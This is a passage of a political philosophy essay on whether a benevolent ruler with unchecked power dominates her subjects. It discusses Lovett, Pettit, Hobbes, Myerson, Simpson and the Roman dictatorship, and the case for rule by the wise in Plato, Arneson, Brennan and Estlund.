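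Lovett and Pettit disagree about unjust laws that officials apply strictly. Suppose a law bars women from owning newspapers, and officials enforce it to the letter, with no discretion. Lovett considers the law a serious injustice but does not think the officials who apply it have arbitrary power over women. Pettit holds that the state that imposes the law dominates women who have no share in controlling it. Lovett's view has the advantage of keeping domination separate from other kinds of injustice. Its drawback is that a group can live under thoroughly oppressive rules and not count as dominated.

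Price had already attacked a simpler version of the idea, the common definition of liberty as "a government by laws, and not by men". He replied that if one man makes the laws, living under them is no different from slavery. This is a good reply to the slogan, but it doesn't refute Lovett, because if one man can make any law he likes, no rule constrains his lawmaking, and his power is arbitrary by Lovett's definition too. Both philosophers would therefore condemn the Regent's power as it stands.

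Lovett and Pettit would disagree about a benevolent dictator who accepted strict limits without holding elections. Suppose she can make only general laws, with two years' notice, and cannot infringe the basic liberties. Independent courts enforce these limits with the army's support. Lovett could say that her power is now hardly arbitrary. Pettit would say that she has less discretionary power but her subjects still have no control over it.

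Lovett's remedy mostly answers the objection set out at the beginning. It makes premise 1 false, because the Regent can no longer infringe the basic liberties at will, and premise 2 false, because the courts can stop her. Anyone who still objects must be objecting to something else, most likely that her subjects lack an equal say in the laws. Kantians count that as the infringement of a right, so they would not accept that premise 1 is now false. But people who think of rights as protections for speech, movement, property and so on need a separate argument that a limited government must also be democratic.

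Pettit's practical reply is that rules need people to enforce them. If the subjects have no part in enforcing the limits on the ruler, they depend on the judges and officers who do. So even someone who accepts Lovett's definition has reason to value popular control as a support for the rules.

### Can the Regent bind herself?

Suppose the Regent accepts this objection and decides to grant her people a constitution. Thomas Hobbes's argument in chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651) implies that it could not bind her. He wrote that a sovereign is not subject to the civil law, because he can repeal any law that troubles him, and someone who can free himself whenever he likes is already free. He added that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound", because whoever can bind can also release.

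Hobbes's claim that someone bound only to himself is not bound is clearly right about a constitution that the Regent can repeal by decree, even one with a clause forbidding repeal, if she can repeal that clause too. But it doesn't apply once she is bound to other people. A landlord who promises himself not to raise the rent can release himself from the promise, but if he freely sells the house to his tenant, he can't get it back by changing his mind. Similarly, the Regent can limit herself by giving other people the power to hold her to the limits, which means giving up the appointment of judges, the power to amend the charter and sole command of the army. Hobbes would say that she is then no longer sovereign, and she could agree, since she meant to give up that power.

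It does not matter that the constitution began as a gift, because Price objected to liberties that someone could still take back. If the Regent can no longer take back her subjects' liberties, those liberties do not depend on her will, even though she granted them.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, study a case in which this kind of limit seems to have changed what people believed about a government. They begin by observing that the same rules have very different effects depending on whether a ruler can easily revise them. A ruler might convince people that he will keep to the rules either by building up a record of responsible behaviour or by submitting to constraints that leave him no room to break them. They say the first has very rarely worked, because rulers sooner or later ran short of money.

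A ruler who expects to borrow again has a reason to repay his debts, but that reason weakens when a war threatens his survival, because he may lose his throne before he can benefit from future loans. It also weakens when he finds another lender. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were lending on a larger scale. Stuart kings often used threats to obtain loans. In 1604–5 the Crown took a forced loan of £111,891, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609.

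In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters replaced James II with William and Mary. From then on, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements, and the judges became independent of it. North and Weingast report that government borrowing rose more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697. They infer that lenders had become much more confident of being repaid, and say later events justified this confidence.

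The evidence shows that lenders trusted constraints more than they had trusted kings, but not that they objected to unchecked power in itself, since lenders care mainly about being repaid. Parliament represented people with wealth, and the new constraints made their property safer, not everybody's.

Vetoes are also limited because their effect depends on what happens if nobody acts. Woodruff (2010) reports that David Stasavage made this criticism of North and Weingast. Parliament could stop the king from repudiating his debts, but this did not ensure that he could raise the taxes to pay them. Similarly, a court that forbids the Regent to close the editor's newspaper will not save it if the paper depends on a postal subsidy that lapses every year unless the Regent renews it. A constitution that protects people only against new acts leaves them exposed wherever the ruler can hurt them by doing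 nothing.

### Why an autocrat needs a court that can depose him

North and Weingast add that a constitution has to be self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties must have an incentive to keep to it after agreeing to it. It is not obvious why a ruler with an army would have that incentive. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, offers an explanation that does not assume the ruler's goodwill.

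Roger Myerson, an economist at the University of Chicago, imagines an island whose ruler collects all its revenue. Challengers arrive at unpredictable times, and the ruler has to defeat each one in battle. His chance of winning depends on how many captains fight for him and how many fight for his rival. Fighting is costly for the captains, who get their reward afterwards, as a share of the revenue for as long as their leader stays in power. The argument then goes as follows:

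1. Captains will fight only if they expect the leader to reward them.
2. Once he has won, he doesn't need them until the next challenger arrives, so he is tempted to keep their share.
3. No outside authority can enforce his promise, so only the captains can punish him for breaking it.
4. If each captain deals with him separately, he can cheat some of them without the others finding out. Captains foresee this, so he can recruit only a few.
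5. If the captains meet regularly at his court, he can't cheat one without losing the trust of all. But if all they can do is refuse to fight next time, he still keeps the whole revenue until the next challenger comes, which may be worth more to him than keeping his word.
6. If the court can depose him at once, he gains nothing by cheating. Captains can now believe his promises, so he can recruit many of them.
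7. Once his rivals have courts like this, a leader without one cannot recruit anybody.

Myerson's numerical example shows how large the difference is. The island yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and a battle costs each captain 5. When every leader has a court that can depose him, each recruits 30 captains and has to pay them 2.5 a year each, or 75 in total, which leaves him 15. With future income discounted at 5 per cent a year, keeping his promises is worth 100 to him in a time of peace. If the court could only withhold its support in the next battle, he could cheat and keep the full 90 a year until then, which is worth 360, so no sensible captain would trust him. If the court can depose him immediately, cheating is worth nothing, so captains can trust him.

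So an ambitious leader does better by making himself removable. Myerson concludes that even autocrats usually have a kind of personal constitution, made up of what their supporters expect of them. He accepts that Ivan the Terrible and Stalin terrorised their own courtiers. Established tyrants can do this by spreading so much suspicion that nobody dares to coordinate against them. Myerson treats such cases as exceptions in which the early supporters misjudged their leader, but Stalin's rule still did enormous harm to the people who lived under it.

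If this is right, rulers whom nobody can remove are rare, and premise 2 is false of most real dictators in relation to their generals. But this may not protect the editor, who is not a general. The court in the model protects its own members, and Myerson points out that a leader may lose none of his courtiers' trust by cheating people they regard as outsiders. A ruler who answers to thirty captains can still do as he likes to everyone else, so long as the captains don't object.

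On this model, protection could spread because a leader who has always professed obedience to a constitution will alarm his supporters if he openly breaks it. They will wonder which of his other commitments he means to break. The editor is then safe to the extent that officers and officials would desert a ruler who closed her newspaper illegally. Myerson warns that a democratic constitution is in danger when its most powerful office-holder can be confident that his supporters would still trust him after he openly violated it. He thinks this is a particular problem for new democracies, whose leaders often built their following through violence or corruption.

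The Regent is better placed than those leaders. Her officers have never seen her violate anyone's rights, so an order to seize a printing press would shock them. Her good record would therefore help a constitution to work, though it could not replace one. But her officers have also spent thirty years obeying her personally, and may assume that she has a good reason for any order she gives.

It would also be unusually hard to find out whether the Regent's constitution had worked. A bad ruler who complies after losing a court case has probably been forced to, but the Regent may comply simply because she is keeping her word, as she always has. Her subjects would learn for certain that the limits bind her only if she gave an unlawful order and her soldiers refused it, and she is very unlikely to give one. Her officers may be ready to refuse even if no one can tell, but her subjects could live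 under the constitution for decades without learning whether it binds her.

### Designing for knaves and angels

The most familiar reason for limiting rulers is that bad ones may come to power. This differs from both the republican reason and Myerson's. In his essay "Of the Independency of Parliament", David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone who designs a constitution should suppose every man to be "a knave", with no aim but his private interest. He knew that most people are not like this, and remarked that it was strange for a maxim to be true in politics but false in fact. James Madison gave similar advice about the American constitution in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), where he warned that enlightened statesmen would not always be in charge.

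This is advice about risk. We don't know who will hold power next, a knave could do enormous harm, and checks guard against that harm with fairly little burden. Madison drew the consequence in *Federalist* No. 51, where he wrote that if angels governed men, government would need neither external nor internal controls. Someone who accepts premise 3 has to disagree, at least if the angels could still choose to do wrong. To a republican, people governed by unchecked angels would still have masters, even if the angels treated them extremely well.

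Myerson gives a third reason for a leader to accept a check, which is that it makes him stronger. His leader would want one even if he cared nothing for his subjects' safety or freedom.

All three reasons support independent courts and removable rulers, so people can work together on a constitution without settling which reason is right. The reasons lead to different conclusions when someone proposes relaxing these checks, which cause delay and sometimes block good policies. If checks are only a safeguard against abuse, it makes sense to relax them for a ruler who has proved unusually trustworthy, as Locke said the English did for their best princes. If unchecked power is objectionable in itself, a ruler's good character is no reason to relax them, though an emergency might be.

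### The Roman dictator

The word "dictator" was originally the title of an emergency office with limits. In the Roman Republic, one of the two consuls, the chief magistrates, named a dictator, usually at the Senate's request. The dictator had a particular task, most often command in a war, and could serve at most six months. The other magistrates stayed in office under his authority. He had very wide powers within his task, and historians disagree about whether citizens could appeal against his punishments.

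Niccolò Machiavelli defended the Roman dictatorship in his *Discourses on Livy*, written around 1517. He argued that it never harmed Rome while the Romans appointed dictators lawfully and for a short time, because a dictator could not abolish the Senate or the people's assemblies or make a new constitution. He contrasted dictators with the Decemvirs, ten men whom the Romans appointed to write laws in the fifth century BC. No consuls or tribunes served alongside the Decemvirs to keep watch on them, and they soon became tyrants.

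A Roman dictator could probably do more to an individual citizen during his term than most modern presidents can. The important limits were on how he gained power and how long he kept it. He did not decide that there was an emergency, did not appoint himself, and could not lawfully extend his term. Locke's prerogative has none of these limits. Under it, the ruler judges when an emergency justifies an act such as pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading, and the people can object only afterwards, if at all.

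The comparison matters for the Regent because her best excuse for keeping unchecked power is that giving it up would lead to civil war. She may be right, but the Romans would have required someone else to certify the danger and a fixed date for her powers to end. She could largely meet the objection by letting an elected assembly decide every six months whether the emergency continues, provided that the army would obey the assembly if it voted to end the emergency. Republicans would say that her subjects were still in her power during each six months, but that power would be temporary and she could not renew it herself.

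The Roman limits worked only while soldiers respected them. In 82 BC the general Sulla took Rome with an army loyal to him, and became dictator with no time limit and a commission to remake the constitution. A few years later he resigned and retired to private life, though no time limit required him to. Cincinnatus, the Romans' favourite example of a good dictator, had also resigned voluntarily. According to the historian Livy, he won his war in 458 BC and gave up the office on the sixteenth day, but he would have had to give it up after six months anyway.

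## Does the objection condemn every government?

Sulla could ignore the six-month limit on a dictator's term because nothing in Rome was strong enough to stop his army. Every constitution has a similar weakness, because the judges, officers and voters who enforce it might misuse their position, and somebody else would then have to stop them. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that if unchecked power is enough to make people unfree, nobody can be free under any government. The objection to the Regent would then apply to every alternative to her.

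Simpson thinks two of Pettit's claims contradict each other. The first is that only an external constraint can remove domination. The second is that the people must be able to control the state by resisting it, through votes, protests, civil disobedience and, in the last resort, revolution, because otherwise the state would be an unchecked ruler too. Simpson's reason is that a people strong enough to bring down a government is also strong enough to crush any one of its members, and nothing outside the people prevents it from doing so.

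### Three masters and a slave

Simpson supports this with two cases, both involving three masters and one slave. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two of them can do it together.

In *Nearly Coordinated Masters*, one of a slave's three masters is ready to interfere with him, but the other two are benevolent and refuse to join her, so he does what he wants. If either benevolent master changed her mind, she and the hostile master could overpower him. Simpson concludes that each benevolent master therefore dominates him. Oddly, the hostile master does not, because she can do nothing until someone joins her.

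*Non-Coordinating Masters* is the same except that the first master is benevolent too. Simpson argues that the three masters still dominate the slave, now jointly. He gives two reasons, both taken from the argument against the single kind master.

First, the slave still has good reason to flatter his masters. It would now take two changes of heart to endanger him instead of one, but he still depends on their goodwill, and Pettit holds that people who need to ingratiate themselves are not free.

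The second reason is that only the masters' own goodwill restrains them. Simpson illustrates this with a young Dalit, a member of the castes once called untouchable, who draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. Within living memory, Indian villagers lynched Dalits for this. The man is strong and carries a knife, so he can deal with a lone attacker. But if an angry Brahmin looks for someone to help attack him, the Dalit depends on the bystanders to refuse, like the slave in the first case. Now suppose that every villager comes to reject caste and believe in the dignity of all. The man then draws water without thinking of danger. But only the villagers' beliefs have changed, and republicans say that a kind master's beliefs cannot make a slave free.

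If this is right, anyone who lives among other people, including a king, president or general, is at the mercy of every gang those people could form, even if they are all saints.

The argument from flattery is as weak here as it is against the Regent, because the young man doesn't need to flatter anyone. But the second argument is powerful, because he seems to be in the same position as the Regent's subjects, who are also safe because of other people's firm convictions. Most of us would call the reformed village a success and the young man free. Anyone who agrees, but calls the Regent's subjects unfree, has to find a difference between the two cases.

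### The Can Do test

One possible difference is that the Regent can act alone. Kolodny once proposed a test on the republicans' behalf, without endorsing it, that picks out this kind of power. Simpson calls it the Can Do test:

1. Imagine that a particular agent decides to interfere with someone.
2. Hold everything else fixed as far as possible, including what everybody else wants.
3. Ask whether the interference happens. If it does, the agent has power over that person.

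The test distinguishes the Regent from the minister and the villagers. If her soldiers stay as obedient as they are now, the Regent can close the editor's newspaper simply by deciding to. A minister in a constitutional state could not do so while the judges' attitudes stay as they are, and no single villager could drive the young man from the well. Step 2 is essential because judges could always change their minds, and if the test allowed for that, no court would count as protecting anyone.

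Simpson objects that the test overlooks powers that people have only together. Suppose people on a beach see a swimmer in trouble and could reach him by forming a human chain. They can save him, although none of them can do it alone and they have not yet formed the chain. Similarly, three officials who must turn their keys at the same moment to launch a nuclear missile have the power to launch it together, although none of them has it individually.

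The power to overthrow a government is of this kind. If we apply the Can Do test to each citizen in turn, nobody can check the state, so the state dominates everyone. Simpson therefore adds a Can Do Together test, in which we ask what would happen if all the members of some group who could coordinate decided to interfere, while everyone outside the group stayed as they are. By this test the people can check the state, but the three kind masters also have power over the slave, and the villagers over the young man. Republicans seem to have to accept either that the state dominates everyone or that groups who could coordinate dominate individuals.

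Republicans could insist that only a single agent can dominate. Simpson replies that a group's power to attack someone is at least as worrying as an individual's. A small change to the Regent's constitution supports him. Suppose she shares power with an equally benevolent brother, and every decree needs both signatures. If she decided to close the newspaper and he still refused, it would stay open, so neither of them passes the test. Yet adding a second unaccountable ruler hardly answers the objection. Republicans can say that the pair are a group agent, like a company or a state, and that the test applies to group agents too. That is reasonable, but they then need an account of which groups have the power to act.

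Kolodny argues more generally that republicans cannot avoid the problem. They hold that any will can dominate, whether a person's, a company's or a state's, and that the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination. Kolodny concludes, in a passage Pettit quotes, that these two ideas together "close off all avenues of escape". He argues that you would suffer if every other will in the world turned against you, and that whoever checks the state could harm you simply by ceasing to check it.

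### What makes a crowd able to act?

In reply, Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, deny that people have an ability merely because they would succeed if they acted together. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people who live nearby are strong enough to overpower her together, but none is strong enough alone. Suppose two of them want to attack her and would gladly work together, but have never spoken about it. Lovett and Pettit say that these two still lack the ability to attack her. Each would have to know that the other wanted to, and know that the other knew this about him. They would also need a shared plan, such as a time and place to meet. They can't easily find each other, because asking a neighbour to help mug someone is dangerous in a decent society.

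Some groups meet these conditions in advance. Lovett and Pettit give the example of a black man walking into a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them tells him to leave, the rest will back that person up. They dominate him even if nobody says a word. Lovett and Pettit call such a group a capable team, rather than a merely potential one.

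On this view, Simpson has not told us enough about the masters in his example. Three masters who have run an estate together for years are probably a capable team, while three who have never spoken are not. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave might reasonably fear even masters who have never spoken, since they could easily come to an understanding. But he would then fear a power they might acquire rather than one they already have.

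This also gives a plausible account of the village. Suppose the villagers went back to their old hatred one at a time, without saying so. Each would assume that the others still believed in equality, and nobody would attack until someone took the risk of speaking up. The Regent does not need to find out whether anyone agrees with her, so if she changes her mind overnight, she can close the newspaper in the morning. The difference is smaller if the villagers remember how the lynchings used to start.

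Lovett and Pettit then argue that a people can have the power to resist its government without having the power to persecute individuals. In a healthy democracy, protesters against an unconstitutional act can count on support, civic groups know how to organise it, and memories of earlier resistance show people how to proceed. Someone who tried to raise the same crowd against a single editor would be condemned. Lovett and Pettit accept that people in some democracies may be too frightened or apathetic to resist, which would leave the government unchecked.

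Their distinction also protects the case against the Regent. Her subjects far outnumber her soldiers, and she would be helpless if everyone disobeyed her. By the Can Do Together test, her subjects can therefore check her, and premise 2 is false of her and of every other dictator. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie similarly concluded that a people whose obedience sustains a despot must be able to withdraw it. Pettit calls this a fallacy, because people who expect one another to obey have no shared plan for disobeying. Critics who say that any possible crowd has power over the young man at the well must also say that the Regent already faces a check.

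### Why groups fail to act

Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, use game theory to make this reply more precise. They say a group is able to interfere only if its members would do so if each cared enough about it.

Suppose that two strangers could stop the editor from travelling, but only if both took part. Each would gain 10 if they succeeded, and would lose 1 by taking part, whether or not they succeeded.

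- If each expects the other to take part, each gains 9 by taking part and nothing by staying at home, so both take part.
- If each expects the other to stay at home, each would lose 1 by taking part, so both stay at home.

In the second situation they would stay at home even if success were worth 1,000 to them. Together they could stop her, but they won't, however much they want to. Larger groups of strangers are even less likely to act, because each person can hope that others will do the work. Ingham and Lovett argue that a well-ordered republic can overcome such barriers when citizens need to control their officials, while random groups remain unable to gang up on anyone. The Regent faces no such barriers, so she will close the newspaper if she wants to badly enough.

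But some individuals also have frightening abilities. The editor's housemate could lock her in the cellar if he did not mind going to prison. Ingham and Lovett do not want to say that he dominates her, so they propose that we may ignore certain possible motives. A motive is "ignorable" if nobody would behave differently once it became common knowledge that the person lacked it. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) People already behave as if the housemate would not go to prison just to keep her at home, so their behavior would not change if this became common knowledge.

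They contrast him with a husband who has the legal power to forbid his wife to take a job. She may be certain that he never would, but employers do not know this, so they do not try to recruit her, and she sees little point in training. She and the employers would act differently if his tolerance became common knowledge, so we cannot ignore his power.

Ingham and Lovett intend this definition to condemn benevolent masters, and it does condemn a Regent whose intentions are at all unclear. A bank unsure of her intentions, for example, might refuse to lend to a newspaper that she could close. But after thirty years, it may be common knowledge that she won't close newspapers. Announcing this would then change nobody's behaviour, so her possible hostility would be ignorable and, by this definition, she would not dominate anyone. Ingham and Lovett could answer that a ruler's intentions can never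 be common knowledge, but then, as with the eyeball test, the objection would depend on uncertainty about her.

### A majority that can change the constitution

In his 2026 paper, Pettit answers Simpson and Kolodny slightly differently. He distinguishes groups that can make new plans from groups that can only carry out plans they already have. A local council can work out what to do about almost any danger to the public. The lifesavers it hires have plans for only a few emergencies, such as a swimmer caught in a current. Pettit thinks that the people in a democracy resemble the lifesavers. They have plans for electing representatives, challenging officials in court and protesting, but none for picking on an individual. Similarly, drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this does not enable them to attack cyclists jointly, because they have no plan for that.

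He gives Kolodny the same answer. Citizens who check the state together have no joint plan for ceasing to check it, just as drivers who keep to the rules together have no joint plan for abandoning them. So citizens cannot jointly decide to withdraw their protection from the editor, but she could still lose it if enough of them separately lost interest in her.

The distinction works well for drivers but less well for voters who can amend their constitution. A referendum gives these voters a ready-made plan, and whoever proposes the amendment decides its content. In Switzerland, any group that collects 100,000 signatures can put an amendment to a national vote. In 2009, 57.5 per cent of voters supported one that banned the building of minarets. The majority restricted a religious minority through a procedure that was already in the constitution.

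Pettit considers a people that changes its constitution by going outside it, as Americans did in 1787. He says the people might come to have this power but don't have it already. But he can't say the same about lawful amendment, since he counts constitutional procedures among the people's ready plans. He also says that lifesavers would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. So whether a group dominates people depends on what its plans allow it to do to them, and a plan for changing any part of the constitution allows a great deal.

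Some constitutions forbid amendments to certain rights, but judges still have the last word on what those rights mean. Others require large majorities for such amendments, which protects a minority only if it is big enough to block them.

Daniel Guillery raises a further doubt in *Domination and enforcement*. Citizens who are ready to defend their constitution have to decide what it requires. Suppose they came to believe, wrongly, that good government required action against some minority. They could then act against that minority using the same organisations, habits and mutual trust that had let them resist bad governments.

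Lovett and Pettit would reply that public opinion would turn against anyone who proposed this. But public opinion is an external constraint on that person and an internal one on the people as a whole, since it consists of their own convictions. Republicans say that the Regent's convictions do nothing to reduce her power, so they can't rely on the people's convictions to show that an organised majority has no power over minorities. Lovett and Pettit have a good answer to the claim that every possible crowd dominates us, but not to the claim that a majority dominates us when it can lawfully rewrite everyone's rights.

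Simpson replied to Lovett and Pettit in *Freedom and Trust* (2019). In his original article, he had already concluded that republicans should stop demanding external constraints. He argued that no institution can guarantee that groups will leave people alone, so everyone's freedom depends partly on other people's civic virtue. He pointed out that older republicans such as Machiavelli thought so too.

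### Good people without a state

Pettit once argued that even perfectly moral people would need a state to be free. Without one, the weak would depend on the goodwill of the strong, however reliable it was, whereas a state can make the strong behave whether they want to or not. Guillery denies that a state would help in this case, because a state that can restrain the strong is even stronger than they are, and somebody has to restrain it too.

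Dividing power between officials makes it harder for any one of them to abuse it, but Guillery thinks it does not reduce what the state can do if enough of its officials agree. A citizen can stop the state only with the help of many others. But good people without a state would also help one another against a bully, would all know this, and could prepare for it in advance. So if the readiness of others to resist frees citizens from domination by their state, it also frees people in the stateless society from domination by the strong.

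This is convincing within limits. Guillery argues only that we need states because of human failings and other unfortunate circumstances, not because of what freedom means. He does not suggest that real societies should abolish their states.

Guillery's argument does not show that the Regent needs no constraint, even though she has none of those failings. In his stateless society, neighbours would stand up to the strong, and nobody has unchecked power over the whole society. The Regent's subjects may be just as virtuous as those neighbours, but by assumption they can't stop her.

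### One ruler or millions

If Simpson is even partly right, no government frees people completely from the power of others. The objection can then count against the Regent only if her subjects are more at her mercy than citizens of a good democracy are at each other's mercy.

Simpson considers this reply the hardest to argue against, but he rejects it. He says that gangs form easily, do terrible harm, and are restrained mainly by conscience, which Pettit says does not count. In Simpson's view, readers in rich and stable countries underestimate the danger because they rarely see crowds act spontaneously. He was writing in Ahmedabad, an Indian city that had anti-Muslim riots years before. But his examples suggest that gangs form much more easily against some people than against others. A crowd gathers quickly where a majority has practice in attacking a minority, but the jogger's neighbours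 have no such practice.

His conclusion about civic virtue doesn't show that the Regent's decency makes her subjects free, even if the villagers' decency is enough to make the young man free. The villagers need some virtue from one another, but if a few of them turned against the young man, the others could protect him. The Regent's subjects depend entirely on her virtue, and nobody could protect them if she turned against them.

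This difference is mostly about risk, and Paley could accept it. In a constitutional state, closing a newspaper takes the cooperation of many people, and the editor can warn the public, sue, or try to persuade some of those people to refuse. These options are valuable mainly because they make closure less likely, though she might also value being able to defend herself.

Guillery suggests a reason that does not depend on risk. The editor and her fellow citizens could each join with others against any one of them. If they are all roughly equal in strength, they depend equally on one another's restraint. He calls this symmetrical domination and doubts that it is troubling, because nobody's status is lower than anyone else's. The Regent's subjects depend on her restraint, but she does not depend on theirs, so their relationship is unequal even if they are no more likely to suffer harm than the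 citizens of a democracy.

Gädeke gives a similar answer in her structural account of domination. As Icardi describes her view, a mugger whom any passer-by would stop has only opportunistic power over his victim, but he would dominate a woman if his power over her rested on their society's sexist norms. Most possible gangs have only opportunistic power, while the Regent's power is built into her country's institutions.

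These seem to be the best explanations of why one person's unchecked power is worse than the same power spread among millions. But they make the objection depend on equality. Kolodny thinks it should, though Guillery is unsure whether Pettit would accept this. If a republican holds that any unchecked power makes people unfree, whether or not they have the same power over others, it is much harder to explain why the Regent's subjects are worse off.

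The appeal to equality also raises a problem for democracies with permanent minorities. Suppose that ninety of a hundred villagers belong to one caste and ten to another, and that people side with their own caste. The ninety can always act together against one of the ten, but the ten can never do the same to one of the ninety. So dependence in this village is not symmetrical, even if everyone has one vote. If the Regent took over and guaranteed the ten access to the well, they might have fewer masters than before, though they would still have one.

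## What is the case for letting the wise rule unchecked?

A Regent who guarantees a despised minority the use of the village well does something that their neighbours might never vote for. People who favour rule by the wise build on examples like this. If one person would govern better than any assembly, they see no reason to let an assembly, or anyone else, stop her. In its best form, their argument goes as follows:

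1. The best form of government is whichever produces the best results.
2. Some people know much better than others what would produce good results, and care more about producing them.
3. Checks that can stop a ruler from doing harm can also stop her from doing good.
4. If a ruler is wise and good enough, checks on her will prevent more good than harm.
5. So a ruler who is wise and good enough should rule unchecked.

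Paley thought that people lacked nothing under a despot who served them as well as an assembly would. The argument for letting the wise rule unchecked goes further, since it implies that a check on a wise enough despot would make his subjects worse off.

Suppose the Regent decides rightly 990 times out of 1,000, and a court that can overrule her is right in nine cases out of ten. The court will block 9 of her 10 mistakes, but also 99 of her 990 good decisions. It does more good than harm only if the harm from a typical mistake is more than eleven times the benefit from a typical good decision. If she makes one mistake in 1,000, the figure rises to about 111, and if she makes none, the court can only do harm. Mistakes about basic liberties may well be harmful enough to justify a court that deals with nothing else, though the case for even that court weakens as the ruler gets better.

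The argument is compatible with premise 3 of the objection, because unchecked rule by the wise could be justified overall and still be objectionable in one respect. Most defenders of the argument, however, would deny that it is objectionable in that respect.

### Plato on doctors, pilots and laws

The argument is at least as old as Plato's *Republic*, from the fourth century BC. The book's main speaker, Socrates, compares democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm and dismiss the only real pilot as a star-gazer. He concludes that philosophers should rule. Lennox Johnson explains in his short commentary *The Parable of the Ship* that Socrates means successful philosophers, who know what is good for human societies.

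Plato knew that such rulers could take everything the citizens have. Another speaker mentions this power when he complains, on the rulers' behalf, that they own nothing themselves. Socrates answers that the aim is to make the city as a whole as happy as possible. Neither asks whether the citizens might object to being in the rulers' power.

Plato attacks legal checks directly in a later dialogue, the *Statesman*. Its main speaker, a visitor from Elea, a Greek city in Italy, argues that someone is a doctor because he knows how to cure people, whether or not he follows written rules or has his patients' consent. Likewise, he says, the only true government is one whose rulers have real knowledge, with or without laws and whether or not their subjects are willing. Such rulers may even kill or banish citizens if that makes the city better. This argument justifies using the power to infringe rights,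 which the Regent has but never uses. A ruler who cared only about results would infringe rights whenever the results were worth it, so the Regent's perfect record on rights must come from some further commitment.

The visitor compares law to a stubborn, ignorant man who lets nobody disobey or question him, even when someone has thought of something better. Laws have to be general, like the exercises a trainer sets for a whole class, but people and circumstances differ. A doctor who goes abroad may leave written instructions for his patients. If he comes back early and finds their condition has changed, it would be ridiculous to forbid him to change the instructions.

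He then imagines citizens who are tired of greedy doctors and treacherous sea captains. They let an assembly write the rules of medicine and navigation, choose practitioners by lot, put them on trial after a year in office, and punish anyone who does research that might contradict the rules. All the arts would perish, but the visitor thinks it would be even worse if an ignorant official broke the rules for money or to do a friend a favour. So in a city without a true expert, strict obedience to law is the right "second choice". A tyrant is a ruler without expertise who claims the expert's privilege of setting the law aside for the general good.

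People accept laws, he says, because they do not believe anyone could be worthy of so much power, and they expect whoever had it to hurt anyone he chose. They would welcome a perfect ruler, but no one is born plainly superior in body and mind, as the king of a hive is, so they have to write laws. Plato thus treats distrust of unchecked rulers as a fear of abuse, and he rests his case for law on experts being rare and hard to recognise. He later ranks democracy as the worst kind of government when rulers obey the law and the best when they do not.

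His comparison with doctors is less persuasive today, because most people now think that a surgeon who operates on an unwilling adult wrongs him even if she cures him. Suppose the law allowed one brilliant surgeon to operate on anyone without consent, but she always asked first. A reader who would still want to change that law probably has some sympathy with premise 3.

### Does anyone have a right to a share of power?

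Richard Arneson, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, defends the first step of the argument in articles such as *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004). He holds that any right to a share of political power depends on the effects of having it. Voters exercise power over other people, since a winning majority imposes its laws on everyone. In Arneson's view, people are entitled to power over others only if this leads to better results. Parents' authority over their children seems to work like this. A father who uses it badly enough should lose it, however much he values being in charge.

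Arneson does not recommend dictatorship. He thinks democracy probably produces the best results in modern conditions, and that these results are its whole justification.

This is a strong argument against people who claim the vote as a birthright, but it fits the newspaper editor less well, because she may not want power over anyone, only for the Regent not to have unlimited power over her. Arneson could reply that somebody, such as a judge, would have to be able to overrule the Regent, and that the judge's use of this power would affect everyone's lives for better or worse. So the judge's power must also be justified by its results. That seems right, but it leaves open whether being in the Regent's power is itself a bad result for the editor.

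In *Against Democracy* (2016), the Georgetown philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. He compares voters to a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence or convicted a defendant out of prejudice, it would be wrong to enforce their verdict. Voters also make decisions about other people's lives, liberty and property, and surveys regularly find that many of them do not know basic political facts. Brennan argues that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions of this kind.

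He discusses several remedies. The state might give the vote only to people who pass a test, give extra votes to those who do, or let a council of well-informed citizens veto laws. Or everyone could vote and answer some factual questions, and statisticians could then estimate how the public would have voted if it had been well informed.

None of these proposals would create a Regent. Brennan says an epistocracy could keep the separation of powers, judicial review and a bill of rights, though he wants to judge these institutions, too, by their results. A reader can therefore accept his whole case against equal votes and still hold that nobody should govern unchecked. The jury comparison supports this, since even an excellent jury works under a judge, and the defendant can appeal.

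Brennan also denies that having a vote protects a person from domination, because a single vote almost never decides an election. Republicans can agree that one vote alone doesn't protect a person, but they think the editor is protected because officials answer to millions of voters together. If a knowledge test disqualified a random tenth of these voters, officials would still have to answer to the rest. But if most of that tenth belonged to one poor minority, politicians could safely ignore that minority.

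### Estlund on experts and bosses

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, coined the word "epistocracy" but opposes that form of rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he grants that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know better than the rest which those are. Like Price, he denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule. He replies to anyone who thinks it does, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A woman may know much better than her sister how the sister should spend her money, but that gives her no authority over the sister's bank account.

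Estlund holds that authority over others requires a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people disagree about who is wise, so a claim to superior wisdom fails this test. Even a seemingly neutral criterion such as education could favour a group with hidden biases, since educated people tend to differ from others in class and race. Those biases might do more harm than the group's knowledge does good, and people could reasonably suspect this even without proof.

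A consequentialist can answer that the argument for wise rulers rests on the results of obeying them, not just on their knowledge. Estlund himself describes a flight attendant who knows what to do after a plane crash and orders a passenger to help the injured. Estlund thinks the passenger must obey even if he refuses to accept her authority. If an emergency can make an expert the boss, perhaps the many deaths that bad government causes every year can do the same. Estlund could reply that nobody at the crash can reasonably doubt who should give the orders, while people can reasonably doubt who should govern. That reply works against most would-be rulers, but it is weaker against a Regent whose wisdom all her subjects have come to acknowledge.

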